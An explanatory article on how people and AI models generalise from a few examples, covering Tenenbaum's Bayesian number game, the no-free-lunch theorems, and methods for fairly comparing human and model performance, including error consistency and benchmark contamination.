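# How people and AI systems generalise differently from a few examples, and what that means for working together

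## What generalising from a few examples involves

Generalisation means applying what was learned from particular examples to new cases. A child who has met three dogs recognises a fourth, and a spam filter that has processed a million labelled emails sorts the next one. Psychologists study how people generalise, and computer scientists treat generalisation as the central aim of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs derive their behaviour from data instead of hand-written instructions. Both fields bear on a practical problem. People increasingly instruct AI systems by example, but a person and a system that have seen the same few examples sometimes treat the next case differently. Much of this difference comes from the leanings each learner had before seeing the examples.

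### One pair of numbers, many rules

A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the others. You aren't told the rule, but you learn that the program accepts 2 and 8. Which other numbers will it accept?

"Even numbers" fits. So does "powers of two", and so does "numbers below 10". A candidate rule of this kind is a *hypothesis*. These three agree about 2 and 8 and then go separate ways:

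| New number | Even numbers | Powers of two | Numbers below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | accept | accept | accept |
| 5 | reject | reject | accept |
| 6 | accept | reject | accept |
| 16 | accept | accept | reject |

The *intended rule* is the one the person who chose the examples had in mind. Any other rule that fits the examples is an *unintended rule*. A learner that settles on an unintended rule will appear competent until it meets a number, such as 6 or 16, for which the two rules give different answers.

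More examples eliminate some possible rules but still leave more than one. Adding 16 and 64 rules out "numbers below 10", but "even numbers" still fits. So does a stranger rule from Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, "all powers of two except 4 and 32".

A rule that accepts or rejects each number from 1 to 100 amounts to a list of 100 yes-or-no answers, so there are 2^100 possible rules. Learning two of the answers leaves 2^98 rules, about 3 × 10^29. Exactly half of these accept 4 and half reject it, and the same is true of every other number the learner has not seen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general case by the same counting. With n possible inputs, k possible answers and m inputs already observed, k^(n−m) rules remain, and at each unseen input they split evenly among the k answers.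 A learner that gives all the remaining rules equal weight therefore learns nothing about unseen inputs, however many examples it has had.

When several rules fit the examples equally well, the examples can't determine which one a learner chooses. The choice depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one of those rules over the others. "Bias" is not a criticism here, because a learner without any would just be guessing.

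### No free lunch

Computer scientists know this difficulty from the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s. The theorems show that no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other, or better than a coin toss, when results are averaged over every possible problem with equal weight.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with a bowl of oatmeal that turns out tasty or not on each of three mornings. There are eight possible histories, and 128 possible methods of predicting each morning from the mornings before it. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every method therefore gets half its predictions wrong. The sensible method that expects more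 of the same does no better than the perverse one that expects the opposite, because histories in which the oatmeal keeps changing count as much as histories in which it stays the same.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are, on average, equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald dispute this because the average gives equal weight to every conceivable history. Nobody has given a good reason to think all histories equally likely, and assuming so in effect assumes that learning is impossible, since the past then carries no information about the future. They do accept a more modest conclusion from the theorems, which is harder to escape: any mechanical procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must contain an inductive bias. They add that many standard methods also require the user to supply a model, meaning an explicit set of candidate hypotheses. This makes the bias visible,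 and one can prove that the method does well relative to the chosen model.

A biased learner succeeds to the extent that its biases match the rules that actually occur. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula for this, which expresses performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target rule.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the preferences of modern neural networks largely match the structure of real data, because both lean towards simplicity. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Random data hardly ever have a short description, since at most one string in 512 can be compressed by ten bits or more, but real datasets compress heavily. GPT-3, OpenAI's language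 model of 2020, favoured number sequences with short formulas, and its larger versions favoured them more strongly. Even randomly initialised language models, which had not yet been trained, preferred simple completions.

The theorems therefore allow for a general-purpose learner, as long as it favours some hypotheses over others. But a preference for simplicity does not determine which rule to infer from 2 and 8, because "even numbers" and "powers of two" are both simple.

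### The Bayesian account

To say which rule a learner will prefer, and by how much, one needs numbers. Tenenbaum, a psychologist then at Stanford, supplied them in the 1990s for the very game described above, using Bayesian probability. The learner starts with a repertoire of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h has a *prior* p(h), its plausibility before any examples arrive. It also has a *likelihood* p(X | h), the probability of seeing the examples X if h were the true rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales, so that the results add up to one:

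p(h | X) = p(X | h) p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole repertoire. The result, the *posterior*, is the plausibility of h after the examples. To decide about a new number, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that contain it, rather than relying only on the most plausible one. Tenenbaum calls this hypothesis averaging.

The likelihood largely determines how the model generalises. Tenenbaum assumes that the examples are random draws from the concept. If a hypothesis covers |h| numbers, each has probability 1/|h| of being drawn, so n independent draws have probability 1/|h|^n, or zero if any example falls outside the hypothesis. Under the resulting *size principle*, the smaller of two hypotheses that fit the examples has the higher likelihood, and the ratio between their likelihoods grows exponentially with the number of examples.

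There are 50 even numbers between 1 and 100, and 6 powers of two from 2 to 64. If the rule were "even numbers", drawing 2 and 8 rather than, say, 38 or 94 would be a bit of a coincidence. The size principle quantifies this coincidence. One example that fits both rules favours "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Two examples favour it by (50/6)², or about 69 to 1, and four examples, such as 2, 8, 16 and 64, by about 4,800 to 1.

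Suppose the learner considers only three rules, "powers of two", "even numbers" and "numbers below 10", which covers nine numbers, and finds them equally plausible at first. After seeing 2 and 8, it gives "powers of two" a posterior probability of about 69%, "numbers below 10" about 30% and "even numbers" 1%. Averaging over the rules then gives the probability that each new number belongs: 100% for 4, 70% for 16, 31% for 6 and 1% for 10. After two more examples, 16 and 64, every prediction is close to 0% or 100%.

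The possibilities do not always narrow so quickly. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, the best candidates are intervals of nearly equal size. "16 to 23" covers eight numbers and "15 to 24" covers ten, so even four examples favour the narrower interval by only 2.4 to 1. Many overlapping intervals remain plausible, so the predictions fade gradually with distance from the examples. Tenenbaum's main point was that the same arithmetic can produce either all-or-nothing rules or graded similarity, depending on the examples. The model's predictions correlated closely with the judgements of eight people.

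These ratios leave out the learner's priors, which can outweigh them. Suppose a learner begins by finding "even numbers" a hundred times as plausible as "powers of two". After two examples it still prefers "even numbers", by 100 to 69. A third example that fits both rules puts "powers of two" ahead by almost 6 to 1. Until then, this learner and one that started with no preference between the rules would disagree about whether 6 fits, even though both had seen the same examples and reasoned correctly.

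"All powers of two except 4 and 32" covers only four numbers, so after 2, 8, 16 and 64 the size principle favours it over plain "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, about 5 to 1. Yet hardly anyone would believe it. Only a very low prior makes it implausible, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine that prior, so Tenenbaum had to build it into his model. He divided the model's 5,083 hypotheses into mathematical properties and intervals of consecutive numbers, and gave each family half of the prior probability. He took the two families from earlier analyses of which digits people find similar. The theory explains how a learner with human-like leanings should use examples, but the modeller has to supply those leanings.

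How the examples were chosen also matters. If you had proposed 2 and 8 yourself and the program had only confirmed them, 38 and 94 would be missing because you didn't propose them, and their absence would give you no reason to favour a rule that covers fewer numbers. A good fit between the theory and people's answers also doesn't show that the brain performs these multiplications. Tenenbaum offered the theory as an account of what the mind computes, and left open the possibility that it does so by simpler procedures.

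### Where the leanings come from

People's priors come most obviously from evolution, development and experience. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) credit people with strong common-sense priors about how physical things and other people behave, and trace them to evolution, experience or both. People clearly learn the concept "powers of two" late, so a four-year-old who lacks it and a programmer who meets it constantly may well draw different conclusions from the examples 2 and 8.

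Past success with simple rules cannot fully explain why we expect them. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that learning from past problems which rules to expect is itself a learning problem, so the same count applies to it. It also applies to evolution. They imagine a population of creatures, each of which computes some fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18 and survives a day only if it returns that day's number unchanged. On the first three days the numbers are 4, 8 and 11. All the survivors handle those three correctly, but if the original population contained every possible function in equal measure, only one survivor in 19 will get a new number right on day four, which is no better than chance. Evolution and experience can greatly strengthen an existing bias towards some rules, but they cannot create the first one. In nature, they suggest, chemistry provided it, because molecules form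 simple circuits more readily than complicated ones.

In AI models the sources are easier to list, but no easier to separate. One is architecture, the arrangement of the network before any training. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, have a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. The untrained models that Goldblum and colleagues tested had a preference for simple sequences, which is good evidence for this source because training data cannot have produced it. Another source is pretraining data, the very large general collection on which a model first trains. A language model trained on school textbooks and programming manuals has processed the powers of two many times, but hardly ever the powers of two without 4 and 32.

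The training method also affects how a model generalises. Developers may add penalties that favour some solutions over others. They also choose what the model optimises. A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and developers then usually adjust it using examples of instructions and human ratings of its answers. Ilievski and colleagues point out that such objectives are only proxies for what people want, and that researchers only partly understand how the resulting models generalise.

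People and AI systems could nonetheless share a preference for simple rules. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that no computer can fully carry out, formalises that preference by giving every possible program a prior probability that shrinks with the program's length. But a rule with a short name in one language may need a long definition in another, and Ebtekar and colleagues concede that almost any preference can pass for simplicity if one picks the language to suit it. They propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. On that view, a person and a model with different histories could both prefer the simplest rule and still choose different ones.

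### Two ways to give a model examples

A person who wants a model to learn from 2 and 8 has two main options. The easier is to write the examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. A model's use of examples in its prompt is called *in-context learning*. It doesn't change the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so a later prompt without the examples goes to the same model as before. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of example numbers in prompts and asked about every number from 1 to 100. In this test the model, unlike people, rarely generalised from a single example.

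*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the parameters of an already trained model. Its effects persist in every later conversation, including those that have nothing to do with numbers.

In loose Bayesian terms, pretraining supplies much of the prior and a prompt supplies the data, while fine-tuning changes the model that will process later data. The comparison is rough, because a language model may not hold anything like a list of hypotheses with probabilities attached. But it makes one finding less surprising, which is that a model can generalise differently from the same examples depending on whether they are in its prompt or used to fine-tune it.

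### Process, product and operator

Comparisons between people and machines are confusing partly because researchers use "generalisation" to mean several things. Ilievski and colleagues distinguish three. As a *process*, generalisation is the construction of a rule or concept, usually from examples. As a *product*, it is the result of that process, such as an explicit rule, a typical case, a set of remembered cases or a probability distribution. As an *operator*, it is the application of that product to new data. For example, when someone sees 2 and 8 and thinks "powers of two", forming that rule is the process and the rule is the product. Using the rule to decide that 16 also belongs is the operator.

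Generalising can mean abstracting a rule from instances, as here; extending an existing rule to further situations, such as numbers above 100; or adapting the rule to a new setting by analogy, as when someone who has understood powers of two expects a similar game with powers of three. The mathematical theory of machine learning deals mostly with abstraction, and mostly assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Without that assumption, it offers no general guarantees.

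Ilievski and colleagues' central claim is that people tend to form sparse, abstract concepts that they can recombine and carry into new domains, whereas statistical AI, which includes neural networks, extracts patterns from large amounts of data. These different processes lead to different products, which then behave differently on new cases. According to the article, people are good at combining known parts into new wholes, using common sense, abstracting from a few examples, and coping with noise and unfamiliar conditions. Statistical machine learning is good at handling large and complex data efficiently, making accurate inferences, and approximating almost any function. Both overgeneralise, people by stereotyping and language models by "hallucinating", or stating falsehoods in place of facts.

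This perspective paper combines existing work from AI and cognitive science. It grew out of a seminar in May 2024 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it on 15 September 2025, according to Bielefeld University's *humans and machines learn differently* (2025). The list of strengths is expert judgement, because the paper's 25 authors did not compare people and models on the same task.

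Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, thinks this judgement is out of date. He objects that much of the argument targets traditional machine learning, and that it shifts from "it can't" to "we don't know how it does it" when it discusses recent generative AI. He also criticises the claim about human common-sense priors, which he regards as a scholarly way of saying that people just know.

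The article itself gives him some support. Its summary table lists statistical methods as unable to learn from a few samples, but its text describes the few-shot and in-context learning of large language models as remarkable. The article says the table was scored strictly, with no partial marks, which explains the entry but doesn't make it a good description of a language model. The article's use of the no-free-lunch theorem is open to a similar objection. It states that the generalisability of statistical machines is constant when averaged over all distributions, assuming no prior knowledge. But the theorem applies to people too, and a pretrained model has a great deal of prior knowledge and is never used on all distributions.

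Ilievski and colleagues reply that success on a few-shot test proves little if the test was in the training data. They cite a study in which ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks older than its release and much worse on newer ones. What looks like learning from a few examples may therefore sometimes be memory. This is a good reason to distrust particular scores, but it does not show that language models cannot learn from a few examples. Downes takes the view in a short blog note that people and neural networks learn in more or less the same way, and he offers no experiment either.

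On balance, the list of strengths describes a classifier that learned one task from scratch much better than a current language model. This objection doesn't affect the distinction between process, product and operator, which does not depend on the list. Two learners can give the same answer for every number in a test, one because it has learned the rule "powers of two" and the other because it has memorised the answers, and then give different answers for the first number that wasn't in the test.

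## How to compare people and models fairly

After seeing 2 and 8 as examples of a set, a person and a model may agree that 4 and 16 also belong, even though one has inferred "powers of two" and the other "even numbers". A fair comparison has to reveal this difference and rule out other reasons for different answers, such as a confusing instruction or an answer in the wrong format.

### Performance and competence

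*Performance* is what someone does on a test, and *competence* is the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. A student who cheats can perform well without the competence, and a native speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" can still slip and say "I swimmed yesterday." Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction in the 1960s, and linguists and psychologists have used it since. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected it.

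His examples come from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but poor motor control could explain that. In puppet shows, babies stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they expected the floating object to fall. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

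*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines an AI model's competence, without mentioning knowledge, as its computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. Nobody can observe this capacity directly, so researchers infer it from performance and can overestimate or underestimate it.

One mistake is to assume that a model with a good test score has the ability that score would indicate in a person. A short arithmetic test works well for people because someone who gets ten sums right can almost certainly do an eleventh, but a model could get the same score by having memorised the ten answers. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, list the use of tests meant for people among five human-centred assumptions they want researchers to question.

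The opposite mistake is to deny an ability because it appears in an unfamiliar form. Millière and Rathkopf call this *anthropocentric bias* and describe two varieties. The first, *auxiliary oversight*, is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence, even when something unrelated to the ability may have caused it. For example, one can test a language model's grammar by asking it which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or by checking which sentence it assigns the higher probability. Hu and Frank found that models often score better with the second method, because the first also requires them to make explicit judgements about grammar.

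The second variety, *mechanistic chauvinism*, means dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network using a general procedure different from ours can still add, because it can handle new sums, which a stored table of sums can't.

A model's unfamiliar method hardly matters if you only need correct sums, but if you need to know whether the model will treat the next case as a person would, it matters wherever the model's method and the person's give different answers.

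A fair comparison requires giving people the same test as the model instead of assuming that they would pass it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term *anthropofabulation* for scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies it to criticisms of neural networks.

### Running the comparison

A fair comparison starts with listing rules that fit the examples, then choosing test items on which those rules disagree. If the examples are 2 and 8, testing 4 can't distinguish between "even numbers", "powers of two" and "numbers below 10", because it fits all three, but testing both 6 and 16 can. If the list also includes "all powers of two except 4 and 32", testing 4 becomes useful because only that rule excludes it.

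The number 6 is a *cue conflict*, an item on which two features that normally agree point to different answers. Being even and being a power of two go together in 2 and 8 but not in 6. Vision researchers build such items deliberately. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people and networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. For a cat with an elephant's skin, the answer "cat" or "elephant" shows whether the viewer relied on shape or texture. Marking "cat" as correct makes the human answer the standard, so for these items, reporting how often each learner followed each feature is more informative.

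A fair comparison also gives people and models equivalent instructions and practice. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But according to Millière and Rathkopf, Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. In a study of generalisation, practice items that follow the rule being tested are extra examples of it, so it is better to practise with an unrelated rule, such as "numbers that end in 3", which makes the task clear without giving the answer away.

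A fair comparison also needs to match the form of the input, which is difficult. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used 480 puzzles in which the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another. People saw the grids as pictures. The models received either pictures or tables of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. The digits allowed rules that nobody could infer from a picture, such as "keep the colour with the higher number". When given pictures, the models often misjudged the size of the grid. Since either format could skew the comparison, the researchers reported results for both.

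Firestone suggests three ways to deal with such mismatches, two of which involve matching the limits on people and machines. The first is to give machines human limits, for instance by passing images through a model of the human retina before a network processes them. The second is to make people work under a machine's limits. Some networks classify images that look to us like meaningless noise as a "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, their choices matched the networks' more often than expected by chance.

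Firestone's third suggestion is to give people and models different material where identical material would favour one of them. In one experiment, people recognised objects in small crops of photographs until the crops shrank past a critical size, when their accuracy collapsed. Networks' accuracy declined gradually. This seemingly fundamental difference depended on how the crops were chosen. The researchers had picked them by testing people, and when others picked crops by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

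This seems to contradict Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), who in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* advise researchers to give people and algorithms exactly the same items. But tailored items can show whether two learners work in a similar way, while identical items show whether they give the same answers, which someone planning to rely on a model usually needs to know.

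A fair comparison needs the solver's rule as well as its answer. Beger and colleagues asked each model for a finished grid and a sentence describing the transformation, then sorted the sentences into intended rules, unintended rules that still fit the examples, and incorrect rules. This distinguishes solvers that reach the right grid through an unintended rule from those that find the intended rule but make a mistake in drawing the grid. The sorting takes judgement, and when four raters independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of raters agreed on about 85% of them on average.

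Researchers also have to decide how strictly to score the answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got 60% of the puzzles right when correct grids had to be in the requested format, but 72.5% when the researchers accepted formatting variations such as extra brackets or commas between rows.

The next step is to test each inferred rule on several new cases. In one of the puzzles only two outputs were plausible, a line along the top or a line down the right-hand side, so a model that had missed the principle would still be right about half the time. The chance of guessing five such items correctly is only 1 in 32. It helps to work out what the stated rule implies for every new case before looking at the learner's answers, because a vague rule is easy to reconcile with almost any answer afterwards.

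### Comparing errors

The last step is to compare which items people and models get wrong. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught made-up categories such as "modi" to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network, using six pairs of pictures, with one, three or all six pairs labelled. Averaged over all reported conditions, the children scored about 84% and the network about 81%. But the network did better when size defined the category (95% against about 70%), and the children did better when shape defined it (over 90% against just over 60%).

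The study also shows how hard it is to match training and scoring for children and a network. When a pair had no label, the children heard only "Look at these!", while the network received a signal indicating whether the two pictures belonged together. The children saw each pair for six seconds, and the network trained for 200 rounds. The children's score counted how many of the six category members they found, while the network's score covered both members and non-members. The exact differences between their scores therefore mean little, although these mismatches don't obviously explain why the network did better on size and worse on shape.

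*Error consistency* measures the overlap in errors item by item. Geirhos and colleagues calculate it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists and doctors use to check whether two raters agree:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, a person and a model agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated deciders with the same accuracies would agree by chance.

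Suppose a person gets 80% of the items right and a model 90%. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so the expected agreement is 0.74. If they actually agree on 80% of the items, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. For a test of 100 items, this means:

| Result | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 75 |
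| Only the person right | 8 | 5 |
| Only the model right | 18 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 5 |

Most of the 80% agreement is expected because the people and the model are both usually right. They agree on six more items than chance would predict.

A kappa of 1 means the two err on the same items, 0 means they agree as often as chance would produce, and a negative value means they agree less often than that. When two deciders each score 80% on 100 items, kappa is 1 if they miss the same 20 items and −0.25 if they have no misses in common. This also matters when they work together, because a partner who makes the same mistakes as you can't catch yours.

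On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, Geirhos and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.33 between people, but 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network of the time. The figure for pairs of people is a more useful benchmark than perfect agreement, because even people who rely on the same features don't make identical mistakes.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) describe kappa's limits in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two deciders differ in accuracy, kappa can't reach 1. If they are 80% and 90% accurate, they can agree on at most 90% of the items, so kappa can't exceed 0.62. If only one of them makes errors, kappa is 0 no matter how many, and if neither does, kappa is undefined. A low kappa can therefore reflect a difference in accuracy rather than in strategy.

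Klein and colleagues also explain kappa through a hypothetical case in which the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items, and its results on the rest are independent. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of copied results. Otherwise, kappa is that share multiplied by a correction factor. In the example above, the factor is 1.23, so a kappa of 0.23 corresponds to copying about 19% of the person's results. The factor is exactly 1 when the person gets half the items right, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right half the time.

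Small tests produce unreliable estimates of kappa. For the 100 items in the table, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.46. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items. They also reanalysed well-known comparisons of people with image-recognition networks. The general gap between people and machines remained, but many reported differences between networks were not statistically significant.

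Two deciders must make similar errors if they share a strategy, but even a high kappa doesn't prove that they share one. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always produce the same list by different steps.

### What spoils a comparison

*Contamination* is the presence of test items in a model's training data. Researchers can check for it by comparing a model's scores on older and newer tests, as in the ChatGPT study mentioned earlier. They can also keep the rule behind the items and change their surface, for example by assigning different digits to the colours of a grid. In preliminary experiments using this second method, Beger and colleagues found signs that models had over-adapted to the usual digits in ARC, the set of grid puzzles on which they based their own puzzles.

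A model may score lower on an altered test for reasons other than memorisation. One analogy test asks: if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become? Models did well on such problems, but Lewis and Mitchell found that they did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models do badly without tools. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet as they go. A simple control is to ask separately which letter comes two places after M in the scrambled order. A model that fails this question has trouble with counting, whether or not it can reason by analogy.

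The number of attempts can also distort a comparison. The ARC Prize competition counts a puzzle as solved if either of two runs gives the right answer, whereas Beger and colleagues allowed people and models one attempt each. A model with a 60% chance of solving each puzzle would reach 84% with two independent attempts, without any gain in ability, but a model that always solves the same 60% of puzzles would gain nothing from a second attempt. Reports should therefore give the number of attempts with each score, as well as the amount of computation the model could use before answering, since reasoning models often do better with more.

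An average may not describe anyone in the group. If half the people in a study infer "even numbers" and the other half "powers of two", their average answer to whether 6 belongs is 50%, even though no one is undecided. A model that is unsure between the two rules could match that average without resembling any of the people. Plotting each person's answers separately would show the two groups.

The average also depends on who took part. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how well people solve ARC puzzles, describes its averages as what an internet worker typically achieves at a given rate of pay, and notes that different pay, time pressure or recruitment might have changed them. Whether anyone can solve a puzzle is a separate question, and answering it comes closer to measuring competence. Cowley and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people who are new to the task and asking them how difficult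 they found it.

The rule a model gives may not be the one it used to produce its answer. Beger and colleagues compared the two by hand and found that the rule matched the model's grid, whether or not the grid was correct, in 92% to 98% of the cases they could judge. Mismatches were therefore infrequent, but a model could still give a rule that fits its answer without having used it. A stricter check is to give the model more items in fresh conversations, without asking for a rule, and see whether its answers follow the rule it gave earlier.

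Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test items. The overall rates hardly changed between runs, but a model's stated rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of the cases they could compare. A single run can therefore show roughly how often a model finds the intended rules, but not reliably how it handles a particular puzzle. The human data were also incomplete, because the researchers had no stated rules from people who gave wrong answers and couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind correct answers.

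Finally, results go out of date. In 2024 *H-ARC* reported that people scored higher on average than the best AI systems on ARC, and took this as a sign of a substantial gap in intelligence. By the time Beger and colleagues wrote, reasoning models had overtaken people on the same benchmark. Their experiments used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and they acknowledge not testing models released since.

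Claims about a whole class of systems hold up least well over time. Firestone cites an experiment in which nine convolutional networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. He took this as evidence of a deep difference between people and networks, because none of his three adjustments could explain it. The original researchers attributed it to a fundamental limit of networks without feedback connections. A year later, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reported that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. The nine networks' failure under one training method was good evidence about those networks, but much weaker evidence about what other networks could learn.

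## Rules inferred from numbers, lists and words

Tenenbaum's number game is useful for comparing people with language models because a learner's answers for all 100 possible targets show which rules it favours.

### One number or four

Bazigaran and Sohn took their human answers from an earlier dataset by Bigelow and Piantadosi. It covers 255 sets of one to four numbers, drawn from 79 concepts that range from odd numbers to formulas such as 2^n + 1. At least nine people judged each target. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1-mini the same sets with a brief instruction to answer yes or no, and averaged its answers over ten runs.

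People and o1-mini differed most after a single example. Given one number, such as 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some related to it by a rule, such as multiples of 5. o1-mini accepted little besides the number itself. When the examples were 10 and 3, people's acceptance fell gradually with distance from the examples, but o1-mini's did not. When the examples were 70 and 15, which are far apart, both people and o1-mini inferred a rule.

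Bazigaran and Sohn measured these differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two patterns of answers are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. They first compared people and o1-mini with a Bayesian model that, like Tenenbaum's, split its prior equally between rules and intervals. People diverged from it by 0.36 on average and o1-mini by 0.56. But with four examples, o1-mini came about as close to the Bayesian model as people did.

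The researchers then let the split between rules and intervals vary. The best fit put 90% of the prior on rules for people and 100% for o1-mini, which suggests that the model did not use intervals. But the ten-point difference may mean little, because a learner that rejects all numbers near a single example can push the fitted value towards 100%, whatever concepts it has.

To find out which parts of the Bayesian account matter, Bazigaran and Sohn removed them one at a time. One variant drops the size principle, so that a rule either fits the examples or doesn't. Another keeps the size principle but commits to the single most plausible hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. A third also ignores the priors and chooses whichever hypothesis makes the examples most probable, which is the smallest one that fits. Lower numbers mean a closer match:

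| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, equal split | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, best-fitting split | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Most plausible hypothesis only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Smallest fitting hypothesis, no priors | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The model matches people much less well when it commits to one hypothesis, so Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that people weigh several at once. The same change improves the model's match with o1-mini, so they suggest that o1-mini may not consider several hypotheses in one inference step.

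Both conclusions go a little beyond the data. The last variant predicts no generalisation from one example, because the smallest hypothesis that contains 15 is the interval holding only 15. It improved most on the single-example sets, and to that extent it only describes o1-mini's caution rather than explaining it. The human figures pool at least nine people, so a group divided between "multiples of 5" and "numbers near 15" would look as if each person had averaged over both rules. Ten runs of one model don't contain that variety. The yes-or-no format could also have encouraged o1-mini to reject anything the example didn't establish, and asking it for a probability would help to separate caution from a lack of hypotheses.

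A system can match the Bayesian model closely and still differ from people. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, reanalysed the same human answers and found cases that Tenenbaum's model predicts poorly. After seeing 66 and 78, the model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 53% and "even numbers" only 5%. That ratio comes from the size principle, because there are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100 and 50 even numbers, and (50/16)² is about 10. People largely missed "multiples of 6" or found it less convincing, and leaned towards "even numbers".

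Adjusting the priors raised the correlation with people's answers only from 0.66 to 0.67, but adjusting the likelihoods as well raised it to 0.78. This is consistent with the table, where dropping the size principle slightly improved the match with people. People seem either to favour narrow rules less strongly than the theory predicts or not to notice that 78 is a multiple of 6. Either way, a machine that followed the theory exactly would disagree with most people about whether 68 belongs with 66 and 78.

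OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was the best of the models Bazigaran and Sohn tried. DeepSeek-V3 hardly generalised beyond the examples, and Meta's small Llama 3 model sometimes accepted nearly every number or none. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a model from 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model does with a single example.

### Finding the rule behind a list

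In a list-function task, the learner sees how a hidden rule changes some lists of numbers, then predicts how it will change another. For example, the rule might remove duplicates and sort the remaining numbers from largest to smallest, turning 7, 2, 7, 91, 19, 19, 5, 44 into 91, 44, 19, 7, 5, 2. Rule and colleagues tested people on 100 such functions. People made eleven predictions for each function and saw one more example before each new prediction.

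*Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same functions using two methods. In the direct method, the model wrote a Python program straight from the examples. In hypothesis search, it first proposed 64 rules in plain English and condensed them into eight. It then wrote eight programs for each of these rules, ran them on the known examples and revised any that failed, up to three times. People predicted 52% of the lists correctly, hypothesis search 49% and the direct method 36%.

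The same model therefore looks either clearly worse than people or nearly as good, depending on the procedure used with it. The better result took up to 257 calls to GPT-4o for one problem. Nobody knows how many rules a person silently considers, so it is hard to say whether that many calls gave the model an unfair advantage.

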